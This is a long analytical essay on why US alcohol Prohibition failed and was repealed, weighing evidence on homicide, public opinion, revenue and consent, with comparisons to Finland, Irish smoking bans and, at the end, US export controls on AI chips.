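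Murders known to the police fell after repeal, from an average of 8.6 per 100,000 people in 1930–1933 to 6.5 in 1934–1936. García-Jimeno estimates that repeal was associated with a fall in the homicide rate of 4.6 per 100,000 in a city of average wetness, and with almost no change in the driest city. We would expect this pattern if the fight over illegal liquor had been causing murders. But other things changed in those years too, including federal relief spending, which may have gone mostly to the wetter cities.

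The study has little direct evidence of what people believed. Nobody surveyed them about how much crime they expected, so García-Jimeno inferred it from how cities policed themselves. But a city might have cut its police budget because it had run short of money rather than because voters had lost faith in Prohibition. He also assumed that people learned only from their own city, which he acknowledges in his draft is probably wrong. For example, people in towns that had never had a gang read about the seven men whom gunmen lined up and shot in a Chicago garage on February 14, 1929.

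### If voters had known from the start

This kind of model let García-Jimeno change one assumption and calculate what would have followed. The published study covers different starting beliefs, more divided cities and different political arrangements. The results below come from the 2011 draft, whose estimates differ from the published ones, so the direction of these results is more useful than their size.

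He first supposed that voters had known the true cost of enforcement in advance. Cities would then have policed liquor much less from the start. Without an unpleasant surprise, voters would have changed their opinions little, so the ban could have lasted longer as a law that most large cities ignored. The draft is inconsistent about whether fewer people would have been murdered. Its introduction describes a smaller rise in crime, but its detailed results show almost no difference, because cities with fewer police would have had more ordinary crime.

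He then supposed that each city had both more drinkers and stronger feelings against drink. These cities would have enforced the ban more strictly and suffered more murders, and their voters would have learned sooner how much harm the ban did. But more of those voters would have thought the ban worth the harm, so faster learning would not necessarily have brought faster repeal.

Finally, he ran versions of the model in which one side controlled local policing. When the drys did, enforcement was stricter than most voters wanted, and beliefs changed about two years faster than in the main version. When the wets did, enforcement was weak and people learned slowly. On this account, the drys would have hastened the end of their own law by enforcing it strictly in places where voters didn't want it.

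### Did Prohibition raise the murder rate?

Research by the economist Jeffrey Miron supports the popular view that Prohibition made America more violent. In *Violence and the U.S. Prohibitions of Drug and Alcohol* (1999), he found that the national homicide rate rose when the government enforced its bans on alcohol and drugs more strictly. After allowing for other influences on murder, he concluded that enforcement was a cause. But there is only one national homicide rate to study, and many other things in the country were changing at the same time, so the effect of enforcement is hard to isolate.

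The murder rate may have been rising anyway. In his draft, García-Jimeno notes a mild increase in the cities he studied from the early 1910s, before most of them had gone dry. The old national figures could also show an increase where there was none, because federal death records at first covered only some states. Others joined later, including many in the South, where murder was more common. If the records cover one state with 5 murders per 100,000 people and then add another of the same size with 15, the average doubles to 10, although neither state has become more dangerous.

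Economists can avoid this problem by following the same places over time. *Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?* (Owens, 2011) compared states as they adopted and repealed their own liquor laws, and found that on average the murder rate did not rise when a state banned alcohol. In a later article for general readers, *Evidence from Prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market*, Owens (2014) attributes most of the change in total homicides to the growth of cities and to New Deal spending. She adds that some state bans reduced killings.

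Livingston (2016), in *Murder and the black market*, found that state bans reduced homicides as soon as enforcement began but had no measurable effect after three years. He studied cities between 1911 and 1929 because their residents generally opposed prohibition and the rest of the state imposed it on them, so changes in a city's murder rate were unlikely to have caused the law. García-Jimeno's simple comparison also shows lower murder rates in the early years, though the differences could be due to chance.

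Owens offers a way to reconcile these results. Alcohol can lead to murder when drunk people fight, but a ban can also lead to murder when sellers fight over the trade. Suppose a city has 100 killings a year. If a ban prevents 15 alcohol-related killings and gang wars add 15, the total is still 100, and an economist who looks only at the total will find no effect. García-Jimeno's 15 percent may be mostly killings that enforcement added, in which case it needn't contradict a total that hardly changed.

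Death records of the time rarely give the reason for a killing, but they give the victim's age. In modern data, victims of black-market violence are 60 percent more likely than other murder victims to be in their twenties. People killed in family quarrels and fights are more often under 20 or over 30. Owens (2014), in *The American Temperance Movement and Market-Based Violence*, used this difference to look for gang violence in state records from 1900 to 1940. Under alcohol bans, the homicide rate for people in their twenties rose by as much as 18 percent relative to the rates for younger and older people. The gap was largest in Northern, urban states with many immigrants, and it closed after repeal.

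This is the best evidence that Prohibition caused gang killings, since it is hard to think of another change that would start and stop with the liquor laws and affect that age group most. The inference assumes that the link between age and type of murder was the same in 1925 as it is now.

The finding also complicates the idea that voters learned from experience. Owens points out that newspapers covered Al Capone and his rivals in detail but gave little attention to a fight that got out of hand or a husband who beat his wife. Voters in García-Jimeno's model draw sensible conclusions from the total number of murders, but real voters saw only the killings that Prohibition had caused, not the drunken killings it had prevented. They may have turned against it partly because they overestimated the rise in crime.

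### The campaign for repeal

The wets also had to persuade politicians that opposing Prohibition was safe. William Stayton, a retired naval officer, had founded the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment in 1918, but it had little influence until some of the country's richest businessmen joined. They included the brothers Pierre, Irénée and Lammot du Pont of the chemical company, and John Raskob, an executive at General Motors. In 1928 they reorganized the association. Its new research department published pamphlets on corruption, crime and the cost of enforcement, and the association's advertising that year focused on the same harms.

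The businessmen also wanted to reduce their large income tax bills. Pierre du Pont argued that a liquor tax like Britain's would raise enough to abolish the income tax. Irénée wrote that a British-style beer tax could save one of his companies $10 million. Drys said these men wanted workers to pay the rich man's taxes by buying beer, and that was partly true. But the du Ponts also objected to federal control over matters that the states had once decided, and the scandals described in their pamphlets had happened.

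The Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform did more to change what politicians thought was possible. Congressmen had assumed women would vote dry as a group, because the Woman's Christian Temperance Union claimed to speak for them. Pauline Sabin, a wealthy New York Republican, had favored Prohibition because she thought it would protect her two sons, but she came to think it was teaching young people to drink and despise the law. In 1929 she resigned from the Republican National Committee and founded the new organization with about two dozen other women.

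By the 1932 election, the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform claimed more than a million members, at least twice as many as the Woman's Christian Temperance Union. Joining cost nothing, so the number overstates how many were active. Still, a congressman with a stack of membership cards from his own district could no longer believe that voting against Prohibition would lose him the support of all its women.

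Organized labor had opposed the beer ban from the beginning. Like James Walker, Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, complained that the ban spared the rich. His successor, William Green, asked Congress to allow beer with 2.75 percent alcohol. In the 1920s the unions argued mostly about fairness. After 1929 they could add that breweries, bottle factories and trucking firms would hire unemployed men if beer were legal.

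Meanwhile, the Anti-Saloon League was growing weaker. Its chief strategist, Wayne Wheeler, died in 1927, and donations fell during the Depression. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who never drank and whose family had given the League hundreds of thousands of dollars, announced in June 1932 that he favored repeal. In his letter, which García-Jimeno quotes, he wrote that drinking had increased, that "the speakeasy has replaced the saloon," and that crime had risen to a level never seen before.

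The letter is a good example of someone changing his beliefs but not his moral view. Rockefeller still wanted people to stop drinking, and he didn't mention taxes in the passage. García-Jimeno's draft dates the statement to the late 1920s, but Rockefeller published it a week before the Republican convention of 1932, more than two years into the Depression. He wrote that he had changed his mind slowly, so the date shows only when he thought it useful to express his doubts about the law in public, not when they began.

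### What the polls measured

The Literary Digest, a popular weekly magazine, ran three large polls on Prohibition by sending out ballots through the mail.

| Year | Ballots returned | Keep the ban | Modify it | Repeal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 0.9 million | 39% | 41% | 21% |
| 1930 | 4.8 million | 30% | 29% | 40% |
| 1932 | 4.7 million | 26% | not offered | 74% |

The Literary Digest took many of its addresses from telephone books and car registrations, which left out many poor people, and a large sample could not correct for that. In 1930 and 1932 it mailed about 20 million ballots, and only about a quarter came back. People with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer. The same method failed badly in 1936, when the magazine predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt with 57 percent of the vote. Roosevelt won with about 61 percent.

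The errors may have partly canceled out in the polls on liquor. The poor who had no telephone included Catholic factory workers, who tended to oppose Prohibition, and Southern Baptist farmers, who tended to support it. In 1933 about 21 million Americans voted for delegates to decide on repeal, and roughly 73 percent voted for delegates who favored it. The last poll had come within about a percentage point of that result, though some opinion may have shifted between the poll and the vote.

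The jump in support for repeal between 1930 and 1932 is also smaller than it looks. In 1930 people could choose to modify the law, for example by allowing beer, but in 1932 they could choose only to keep the ban or repeal it. If those who chose modification in 1930 are counted as supporting repeal, support rose from about 70 percent to 74 percent. Even in 1922, some 61 percent of those who answered had wanted to change the law. Over the decade, opinion moved most among people who already disliked the strict ban, as they gave up on a compromise and came to support repeal.

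### The Depression and the 1932 election

National politicians were slow to follow. In 1928 the Democrats nominated Alfred Smith, the wet governor of New York who had signed the repeal of his state's enforcement law. He lost heavily to Hoover, though his Catholicism and the good economy also worked against him. In its last days, the outgoing Congress passed the Jones Law, which made the penalties for Prohibition offenses harsher, and the new Congress was as dry as any before it. A politician in March 1929 would have had little reason to come out for repeal.

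As the economy collapsed, federal receipts from taxes on incomes and profits fell from about $2.4 billion in fiscal year 1930 to about $750 million in 1933. Meanwhile, the government was paying agents to stop a trade it could have taxed. The economists Donald Boudreaux and A. C. Pritchard argue that the loss of revenue was the main reason for repeal. A new income tax had allowed Congress to give up liquor revenue in 1919, and on their account Congress wanted that revenue back when income tax receipts fell.

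House votes fit this timing well. On March 14, 1932, members voted 227 to 187 against bringing a proposal for state control of liquor to the floor. That June, the Democratic convention called for outright repeal and for legal beer in the meantime. The Republicans proposed a new amendment that would let each state decide, with some federal protection against the saloon. In November, Roosevelt won 42 of the 48 states, and many dry congressmen lost their seats.

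The defeated members stayed in office until March 1933. On December 5, 1932, the outgoing House voted 272 to 144 for repeal, six votes short of two-thirds. On February 20, 1933, it approved a revised version by 289 to 121. About a hundred votes had shifted since March 1932, though the House had almost the same members. Some of these congressmen had presumably changed their minds about Prohibition, but most had just seen colleagues who defended it lose their seats.

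By 1933 the parties also differed on Prohibition. In the House in 1917, 69 percent of the voting members of each party had supported it. The roll call in García-Jimeno's supplement shows that in 1933, 85 percent of Democrats but only 55 percent of Republicans voted for repeal. Someone who voted Democratic in 1932 because he had lost his job therefore helped end Prohibition whether or not he cared about it. This makes the election weaker evidence of public opinion on liquor than the separate votes for delegates in 1933.

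### Was it the money?

To test whether money problems turned voters against Prohibition, García-Jimeno compared the budgets of more than 120 cities in 1928 and 1931 with their votes on liquor. He found no relationship. But the revenue argument is mostly about federal taxes. A voter in a bankrupt city had no special reason to expect a federal whiskey tax to help the city, and a du Pont who wanted a lower income tax would have wanted it wherever he lived.

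The dates are a stronger objection, because the desire for federal revenue can't explain opposition that came before revenue fell. When the Literary Digest ran its second poll in the spring of 1930, income tax receipts were still near their peak for the decade, and about 70 percent of respondents already wanted to modify or repeal the law. New York, Montana and Wisconsin had all dropped their own enforcement laws before the stock market crashed.

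Repeal also raised too little money to solve the government's problem. In the first fiscal year after the ban began to lift, federal liquor taxes raised about $259 million, or nearly 9 percent of federal revenue. Income and profits taxes had fallen by $1.65 billion, more than six times as much. Liquor tax receipts grew in later years, and even the first year's money was useful to a government in deficit, but nobody in Congress could have expected them to replace the lost income tax revenue.

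Congress could raise some of the money without amending the Constitution. In March 1933, at Roosevelt's request, it declared that beer with 3.2 percent alcohol by weight was not intoxicating, and taxed it at $5 a barrel. This was about 4 percent by volume, eight times the Volstead Act's limit. Brewers began selling the beer on April 7, eight months before the ban ended. A government that wanted only revenue might have stopped there to see how much the tax raised.

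The learning explanation also fits the timing poorly. In García-Jimeno's data, murder rates began to fall around 1926, and people who had learned by then how much harm enforcement did still elected Hoover two years later. The most likely account combines learning with the Depression. By 1930, years of crime, bribery and easily available liquor had produced a majority that wanted the law changed, much of it in places that had never liked Prohibition. The Depression gave those people allies who cared about jobs and taxes, and it drove the party defending the law from power. Without the Depression, Prohibition would probably have ended later, perhaps through the legalization of beer.

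### Why Congress chose conventions

The Constitution allows Congress to send an amendment to either the state legislatures or special state conventions for ratification. Congress has chosen conventions only once, to repeal Prohibition.

The wets had good reason to avoid the state legislatures. An amendment needed 36 of the 48 states, so 13 could block it. Most legislatures had two chambers, and both had to agree, so the drys needed to hold only one chamber in each of 13 states. Rural districts were still overrepresented, and the Anti-Saloon League had decades of experience pressuring individual legislators. Many legislatures also met only every other year, which could have delayed a decision until 1935.

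Conventions made the choice simpler, because in most states candidates for delegate ran on either a wet or a dry slate. Voters chose a slate, and the convention then met, sometimes for less than an hour, and voted as they had instructed. This came close to the popular vote on ratification that Ohio had tried to hold in 1919 and that the Supreme Court had ruled out. The losing side also could not easily complain, as the wets had for fourteen years, that the people had never been asked.

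The Senate approved the Twenty-First Amendment by 63 to 23 on February 16, 1933, and the House followed four days later. Many states then had to pass laws to set up conventions for ratifying an amendment, which none of them had held before. Michigan's delegates were the first to ratify, by 99 to 1 on April 10. Over the summer, even some Southern states voted for repeal. On November 7, North Carolina's voters refused to hold a convention and South Carolina elected dry delegates, but four more states chose repeal. Pennsylvania, Ohio and then Utah ratified on December 5, and the national ban ended that evening, less than ten months after Congress proposed the amendment.

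### What replaced the ban

Repeal let each state choose its own liquor laws, and some stayed dry. The second section of the new amendment forbids anyone to bring alcohol into a state in violation of that state's laws. This gave dry states constitutional protection against the rail shipments that had troubled them before 1913. The federal government would mostly tax the trade and police the borders between states.

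Rockefeller had paid for a study by Raymond Fosdick and Albert Scott of how states might regulate alcohol after repeal. They recommended letting shops sell weak beer fairly freely and selling spirits only through state-run stores. They reasoned that private sellers always want to sell more, while clerks on a state salary gain nothing from extra sales. About a third of the states adopted some form of state monopoly. Pennsylvania's governor, Gifford Pinchot, supported Prohibition and wanted his state's stores to make buying liquor as inconvenient and expensive as possible.

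Most of the other states licensed private sellers. Sellers had a reason to follow the rules, because a bar that served minors or stayed open too late could lose its license. Many states also barred brewers and distillers from owning bars, to prevent the return of the brewery-owned saloon, and some banned the word "saloon" from signs. These rules gave moderate drys much of what they had wanted while leaving people free to have a glass of beer.

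Taxes required a compromise too. Bootleggers could keep undercutting legal shops if taxes were too high, but taxes that were too low would lose revenue and make heavy drinking cheap. Congress began with a federal tax of $2 a gallon on spirits. Moonshiners stayed in business where state taxes or local bans kept legal liquor expensive or unavailable.

According to García-Jimeno, six states remained dry after repeal: Alabama, Kansas, Mississippi, North Carolina, North Dakota and Oklahoma. All but Alabama and Kansas allowed beer. Other states returned to local option, which let counties or towns ban sales, and some counties in the South and Midwest still ban them. Kansas kept its statewide ban until 1948, Oklahoma until 1959 and Mississippi until 1966. Mississippi had collected a tax on liquor since 1944, even though selling it was illegal there.

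## Was lack of consent the reason Prohibition failed?

Lack of consent explains why the country repealed Prohibition better than it explains why people could still buy liquor during it. Whiskey was easy to make and hide, and very profitable, so bootleggers sold it even in places that supported the ban. Finland's parliament voted overwhelmingly for prohibition, but the ban there also led to smuggling and was repealed. Still, enforcement in the United States broke down most completely where people had never accepted the law, and a ban on something so easy to make depends more than most laws on the public's willing help.

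### The Wickersham Commission's argument

The Wickersham Commission argued that under free governments, people will observe a law, and officials can enforce it, only to the extent that it reflects "the general opinion of the normally law-abiding elements of the community." The government can use force on a minority when most people obey willingly, but if respectable people also break the law, the police, prosecutors and jurors who would have to punish them may be offenders themselves.

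The commission said only that no methods Americans would tolerate could overcome hostile opinion in some states and lukewarm opinion in others. A government willing to search every house might have stopped people drinking in New York, but the commission wasn't writing about that kind of government. Its argument also didn't depend on whether the law's opponents were right. The commission thought it futile to debate what people ought to believe about drink, because their actual beliefs limited enforcement.

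Many people who had opposed the amendment obeyed it at first but, according to the commission, turned against it after seeing how little it achieved and how agents enforced it. Others resented a constitutional ban on something they didn't consider wrong, and people in cities felt that the rest of the country was forcing provincial ideas on them. Even effective enforcement could cause resentment. The government caught some large bootleggers by taxing their profits as income, but many taxpayers thought this amounted to licensing the trade.

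This history makes the argument hard to test. If bad enforcement turned people against the law, lack of consent was partly a result of the failure. The argument can also become circular. Someone who concludes from the number of speakeasies that people rejected the law can't then use that rejection to explain the speakeasies. A fair test needs a separate measure of consent, such as a referendum, and a case where lack of consent would predict a different result than the other explanations do.

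### What the other explanations predict

| Explanation | What it predicts that lack of consent does not |
|---|---|
| Demand was too strong to shift | Drinking hardly falls, even when prices rise |
| Liquor was cheap to make and easy to hide | Bootleggers thrive in dry areas too, and bulky drinks disappear even if people resent losing them |
| Enforcement had too little money | Liquor becomes scarce where governments spend more or manage their agents better, whatever people think of the law |
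| Federal and state governments left the work to each other | Enforcement fails even in states that want it, but works in a country with one national government |
| The Depression made the ban unaffordable | The law survives until the government runs short of money |

As Moore argued, the first explanation is wrong in its simple form, because drinking fell by at least a fifth by most estimates. Demand still mattered, because enough people paid bootleggers' prices to keep the bootleggers in business.

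The second explanation is much stronger. If consent alone had decided what people drank, beer should have been the hardest drink to suppress, because so many people had expected to keep it. But with the same agents enforcing the same law on the same population, beer drinking collapsed while whiskey drinking held up much better. Whiskey was easier to hide and worth far more per truckload.

The timing also suggests that the liquor trade's methods contributed to Prohibition's failure. The commission found that violations were cautious and fairly small until about 1921, when they began to grow quickly. It attributed the early lull to private stocks of liquor, inexperienced bootleggers and uncertainty about how strict the government would be. There is no sign that public support collapsed in 1921, so it is more likely that bootleggers had learned how to run the business and discovered that they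 would probably get away with it.

The commission saw a connection between profit and public opinion. It doubted that anyone could eliminate the profit from bootlegging while so many people, in so many places, would pay considerable sums for a drink. Bootleggers could get rich only because their customers were willing to ignore the law.

The explanation that Prohibition failed for lack of funding was never fully tested, because Congress never paid for a large enforcement force. But the Prohibition Bureau improved after 1927 without making liquor scarce, even in Virginia, where the state cooperated fully. The small budgets were also partly a result of weak consent, since a congressman who thought his voters badly wanted the law enforced would have had good reason to vote for more agents.

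Dividing responsibility for enforcement did some damage apart from any lack of consent, since even some states that favored the law left enforcement to Washington. The commission saw four ways to organize enforcement: a strong federal police force, full voluntary cooperation, an agreed division of tasks, or leaving part of the job to the states. The last three depended on the states' willingness to do their share. In practice, the commission wrote, the country had "virtual local option", meaning the law worked roughly where people wanted it to.

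The Depression may explain when Prohibition ended, though not the bootlegging of the 1920s. *Closing Time* (Howard and Ornaghi, 2021) reports that earlier dry laws also fell when governments needed money. Most states that went dry in the 1850s repealed their laws during the Civil War, perhaps to collect license fees from liquor sellers. The financial panic of 1893 helped to end a second wave of bans, though it also weakened the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which had campaigned for them. These cases suggest that a government is more likely to keep an unpopular dry law when it can afford to, but they don't prove that revenue was decisive, because war and financial panic changed many other things.

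### Counties that chose to go dry

Enforcement worked best in places such as rural Kansas, and García-Jimeno found that opinion turned against the ban most sharply in the wettest places. The consent argument predicts both. But the wettest places were often large cities, and many were ports or close to Canada. A bootlegger in Detroit had a distillery across the river and a huge market at home, while one in a small Kansas town had neither. The difference between wet and dry places therefore reflects geography and demand as well as consent.

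Local bans adopted before 1920 provide another comparison, because the people who lived under them had usually chosen them. Howard and Ornaghi compared rural counties that went dry between 1900 and 1909 with counties in the same state that did so in the following decade, adjusting for differences in population and in attitudes to alcohol. For example, if a county that went dry in 1905 grew by 15 percent between 1900 and 1910, and a similar county that went dry in 1915 grew by 10 percent, they would attribute the extra 5 percentage points to the early ban. This assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have grown at the same rate, and their earlier growth supports that assumption.

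Population and farm real estate values rose in counties that went dry early. Howard and Ornaghi think the ban made these places more attractive to live in, which raised the price of land. Farmers could then borrow more against their land and buy equipment, which made their farms more productive. The effects were larger in counties that already had more banks.

However, the newcomers were disproportionately immigrants and African Americans, who tended to support prohibition less than native-born white people did. They probably came for the jobs and put up with the ban. The study therefore shows that a community could grow under a local ban, with some of the newcomers being people who wouldn't have voted for it.

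This is weaker evidence that local consent made people obey, because Howard and Ornaghi measured land values and population, not illegal sales. The local bans were also much milder than the Volstead Act. People who wanted whiskey could still buy it in the next county or have it shipped to them, so there was less reason for a large illegal trade to develop. Many residents of these counties had already given up alcohol through their churches. Howard and Ornaghi suspect that these laws gave the public and the police less to fight about.

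Research on whether state and local bans reduced drinking is mixed. Howard and Ornaghi cite one study that found almost no effect of state bans on liver disease in the 1910s. Another, which took local bans into account, found up to 30 percent fewer deaths from alcoholism in fully dry states than in fully wet ones. If the second study is right, bans that people chose may have worked better than the national averages suggest, but the study can't show whether the reason was consent or the smaller number of drinkers.

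### Finland's ban

Finland and the United States are the only republics to have adopted national prohibition in peacetime, according to *Questioning Similarities* (Smith, 2017). Prohibition seems to have started with more support in Finland. Temperance societies were the country's first mass movement and were closely tied to Finnish nationalism. Finnish workers used the societies to organize, whereas many American workers associated prohibition with their employers. In 1907 the first Finnish parliament elected by universal suffrage voted overwhelmingly for a ban, but the Russian czar vetoed it. Finland's ban took effect in June 1919, after independence.

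The results were much the same as in America. Smugglers brought in spirits from Germany and Estonia. According to the literary journal *Books from Finland*, people of all social classes broke the law and smuggling was widely accepted. Smith says Finns drank less but were drunk in public more often, with far more arrests in the large cities than before the ban. A historian of Finnish alcohol policy says instead, in Ovaskainen (2026), *Between prohibition and World War II*, that people kept drinking about as much as before. She also describes a shift from beer and wine to spirits, which could explain why arrests rose even if people drank no more. About 70 percent of voters in an advisory referendum at the end of 1931 chose repeal, and state liquor shops opened the following spring.

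Finland had no state governments to share enforcement with, so divided enforcement can't be a general explanation for why alcohol bans fail. The Finnish ban also undermines the idea that a large majority at the start is enough for a ban to succeed. A defender of the consent argument could reply that Finns had stopped accepting the law by the time it began, and *Books from Finland* does say that support had started to dwindle by 1919. But without polls from the 1920s, nobody can tell how much support fell before the smuggling and how much fell because of it.

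The shift to spirits supports the argument from profit and concealment, since smugglers in both countries had the same reason to prefer strong drink. Smuggling after repeal also supports it. According to Finnish Customs, smuggling into Finland continued because taxes on legal alcohol were high. The price difference was large enough to keep some smugglers in business even though people could buy a drink legally.

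Norway and Iceland also had national bans, and both had to make an exception for wine. Smith attributes this to Spanish and French boycotts of Norwegian and Icelandic fish. Pressure from abroad can therefore weaken a ban, whatever people at home think of it.

### Why do people obey laws?

The consent argument assumes that people's beliefs about a law affect whether they obey it. The psychologist Tom Tyler tested this assumption in Chicago in 1984. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 residents for about 25 minutes each, then interviewed 804 of them again a year later, according to *Understanding Legal Compliance* (1991), the sociologist V. Lee Hamilton's review of Tyler's book on the study.

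Tyler compared how often people said they broke everyday laws with three of their beliefs: whether breaking the law was morally wrong, whether the authorities were entitled to obedience (legitimacy), and how likely they were to be caught. He later wrote in *Obeying the Law in America* (2001) that morality had the strongest influence on compliance, followed by legitimacy and then the risk of punishment. He gives Prohibition as an example of a law that was hard to enforce because it diverged from public morality. He also cites a review of research on American drug use, which found that the expected risk of punishment explained only about 5 percent of the variation in who used drugs.

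One problem with the survey is that people don't like to admit breaking the law. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, recall that in the first round all 1,575 people said they had never taken an inexpensive item from a store. For the second round, Tyler added more choices close to "never", such as "almost never", to make people more comfortable admitting small offenses.

A bigger problem is that the survey shows a correlation between belief and obedience, but the belief may not cause the obedience. A man may break a law because he thinks it is unjust. He may also start buying whiskey because his friends do, then decide the law is unjust so he can still think of himself as decent. His survey answers would be the same in either case. Interviewing people twice helps show whether the belief or the behavior changed first, but something else could still have changed both.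 Hamilton praised the data but warned readers that Tyler's causal models were "theories, not facts" and needed replication.

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, criticize the larger body of research that followed. Much of it argues that fair treatment by the police leads people to see the law as legitimate and so obey it. Nagin and Telep find no good evidence that these links are causal. They think people form their views of the law over a lifetime, from their families, communities and history, so a few polite encounters with police are unlikely to change those views much.

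Some experiments support a causal link. Posch ran several with online volunteers in the United States and Britain and found that a sense of duty to obey affected compliance with the law. But the effect may depend on the law and the country. *Legitimacy versus morality*, a study of why people in China obey the law, found that legitimacy mattered for some groups of laws but not others, while the severity of punishment mattered for all.

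Tyler's survey helps explain the choices of the commission's "normally law-abiding" citizens, such as whether to serve wine at dinner or tell the police about a still. Its results make it plausible that many of them disobeyed because they saw nothing wrong with drinking. The survey is much less useful for understanding bootleggers. Few people in a random sample of Chicago residents could have made a fortune by breaking the laws Tyler asked about, whereas a bootlegger who could earn several years' pay from one boatload of whiskey might have broken the law even if he respected it.

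### When people stop reporting each other

*Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) presents a mathematical model of how one person's disobedience makes it easier for others to disobey. Each person chooses how far to go in some behavior, such as evading taxes. People have their own preferences, but they are also worse off when they behave very differently from the person they are dealing with. Someone who stays within the legal limit will report a partner who exceeds it, because the partner's behavior harms him. Someone who also exceeds it keeps quiet, because an investigation could expose him too.

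Suppose the police discover an offender without help with probability p, and people are paired at random. Then

chance of being caught = p + (1 − p) × share of people who obey the law.

If p is 5 percent and 90 percent of people obey, an offender has about a 90 percent chance of being caught. If only 20 percent obey, the chance falls to 24 percent, although the police are working just as hard. Each person who starts breaking the law makes it safer for everyone else to break it. With the same fine and the same police, a law can therefore end up with nearly everyone obeying it or with many people breaking it, depending on what people expect of each other.

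A stricter law also reduces the number of people who can safely report others. Imagine a town of 100 adults where 10 don't drink, 60 drink beer and 30 drink whiskey. If the law bans only whiskey, 70 people can report the whiskey drinkers without revealing an offense of their own. If it bans beer as well and nobody changes their habits, only the 10 nondrinkers can, because the 60 beer drinkers are now offenders too.

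Acemoglu and Jackson conclude that a sudden, very strict law can cause widespread lawlessness, while a series of smaller steps may succeed. People partly copy those around them, so each step changes what seems normal and brings more people close enough to the next limit to comply with it. Prohibitionists' local and state bans had been smaller steps, but the Volstead Act banned nearly all of the remaining trade at once. On this model, a law that allowed weak beer might have kept many more people on the government's side.

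The model also predicts that higher fines reduce the number of offenders but lead those who remain to commit more serious violations. The mildest offenders stop first, and those left are the people who most want to break the law and who expect to deal with each other. Someone who breaks one law is also less likely to report violations of another. A speakeasy owner who witnessed a shooting, for instance, had a good reason not to call the police. So an unpopular law can weaken enforcement of laws that nearly everyone supports.

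Acemoglu and Jackson's article for the economics website VoxEU gives dueling as a historical example. France outlawed it in 1626, and its kings executed officers for taking part. Yet French officers fought an estimated 10,000 or more duels in the last thirty years of Louis XIV's reign. To stop a duel, the authorities usually needed a participant or witness to inform them, and those men often thought honor required the duel.

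The model fits Prohibition only in part. Buying liquor was legal, so a customer could report his bootlegger without confessing to a crime, though he might have had to account for the liquor in his house. But he had little reason to report him, because he wanted the bootlegger to stay in business, whereas the law-abiding people in the model want the offense to stop. Unlike people in the model, those in the liquor trade also didn't meet at random. Acemoglu and Jackson say that private reporting is weaker against smuggling and racketeering, where offenders mostly deal with each other. Reports about liquor would therefore have been scarce even if most of the town approved of the ban. Wide approval would have helped enforcement mainly through people a bootlegger couldn't choose, such as his neighbors and the local police.

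Still, the model shows why weak enforcement and lack of consent are hard to separate as explanations. An agency that looks too small in a city that opposes the law might be large enough in one that supports it, because the public there does much of the agency's work.

### Smoking in Irish pubs

Some rules gain acceptance after they take effect. In March 2004 Ireland banned smoking in nearly all indoor workplaces, including pubs. For a 2006 paper in Tobacco Control, Geoffrey Fong and colleagues interviewed Irish smokers shortly before the ban and again eight or nine months after it began.

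| Irish smokers who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reported smoking in pubs | 98% | 5% |
| Supported a total ban in pubs | 13% | 46% |
| Reported smoking in restaurants | 85% | 3% |
| Supported a total ban in restaurants | 45% | 77% |

The first and third rows show how many had noticed anyone smoking on their last visit. Smoking in pubs almost disappeared, even though most smokers still didn't support a total ban there. People can evidently obey a rule before they approve of it, and their approval may grow as they get used to it. A rule can therefore still succeed if the people it restricts don't support it at first.

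But nonsmokers' opinions mattered too. Most Irish adults didn't smoke, and many disliked breathing other people's smoke. Tyler and Mentovich say that smoking bans became more legitimate once the public understood that smoke harms bystanders. They also point out that workplaces and restaurants are easy to monitor because other people are always there. Staff and strangers who might complain could see a smoker in a pub, and he could obey the ban by stepping outside for five minutes.

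Prohibition required a larger sacrifice than the smoking ban because it left drinkers with no legal place to go for a drink. It also gave the people around an offender less reason to report him. The other people in a speakeasy had usually come to drink too. Prohibition's supporters had good evidence that alcohol harmed others, but the victims were often a drinker's wife and children, who might depend on his wages and would suffer if he went to jail. Prohibition had almost fourteen years to win acceptance, but public opinion turned against it.

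### How much does consent explain?

Nobody can put a percentage on it, because the causes affected each other. But it helps to imagine changing one at a time.

If the whole country had accepted the ban as widely as rural Kansas did, a minority would still have smuggled whiskey or run stills for the profits. But there would have been fewer customers, more states would have paid for enforcement, and local police would have had less reason to ignore violations. Congress might have suspended the law to raise revenue during the Depression, but no large bloc of voters would have demanded repeal.

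If people had resented the ban just as much, but whiskey had been as bulky and hard to hide as beer, drinking would probably have fallen further and stayed lower, and smugglers would have had less money for bribes. Voters might still have ended the ban, perhaps even sooner, because more of them would have felt its effects.

Lack of consent was probably the main reason Prohibition didn't last, and it accounts for much of the difference in enforcement between places such as New York and Kansas. The ease and profit of making and hiding liquor explain better than lack of consent why drinking recovered after 1921 and why even states that supported the law couldn't stop the trade. Small budgets and divided responsibility for enforcement made it worse, but weak consent partly caused both. The Depression mostly determined when repeal came.

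## How far does the comparison hold for restrictions on AI chips?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of them there. This evasion makes the chip controls the best available test of the comparison with Prohibition. Chip smugglers use middlemen and false paperwork, much as bootleggers did. But people can't make AI chips at home, as they could alcohol, and almost no American has to give anything up because of the controls. The people with the most reason to object are Chinese buyers, whom American law can't reach, so enforcement depends heavily on the governments of the countries the chips pass through.

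### Four years of changing rules

Under US export controls, a company must get a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, before it ships a controlled product to certain countries or customers. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of computing power, the Commerce Department began to control advanced chips in general in October 2022. Its earlier controls had targeted chipmaking equipment and particular companies such as Huawei. The department tightened the new rules a year later.

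Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, then developed the H20, a chip for China that complied with the limits. In April 2025 the US government required a license for the H20 too, but lifted the restriction in July. The Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip.

In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, the bureau issued a broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The industry and American allies protested, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

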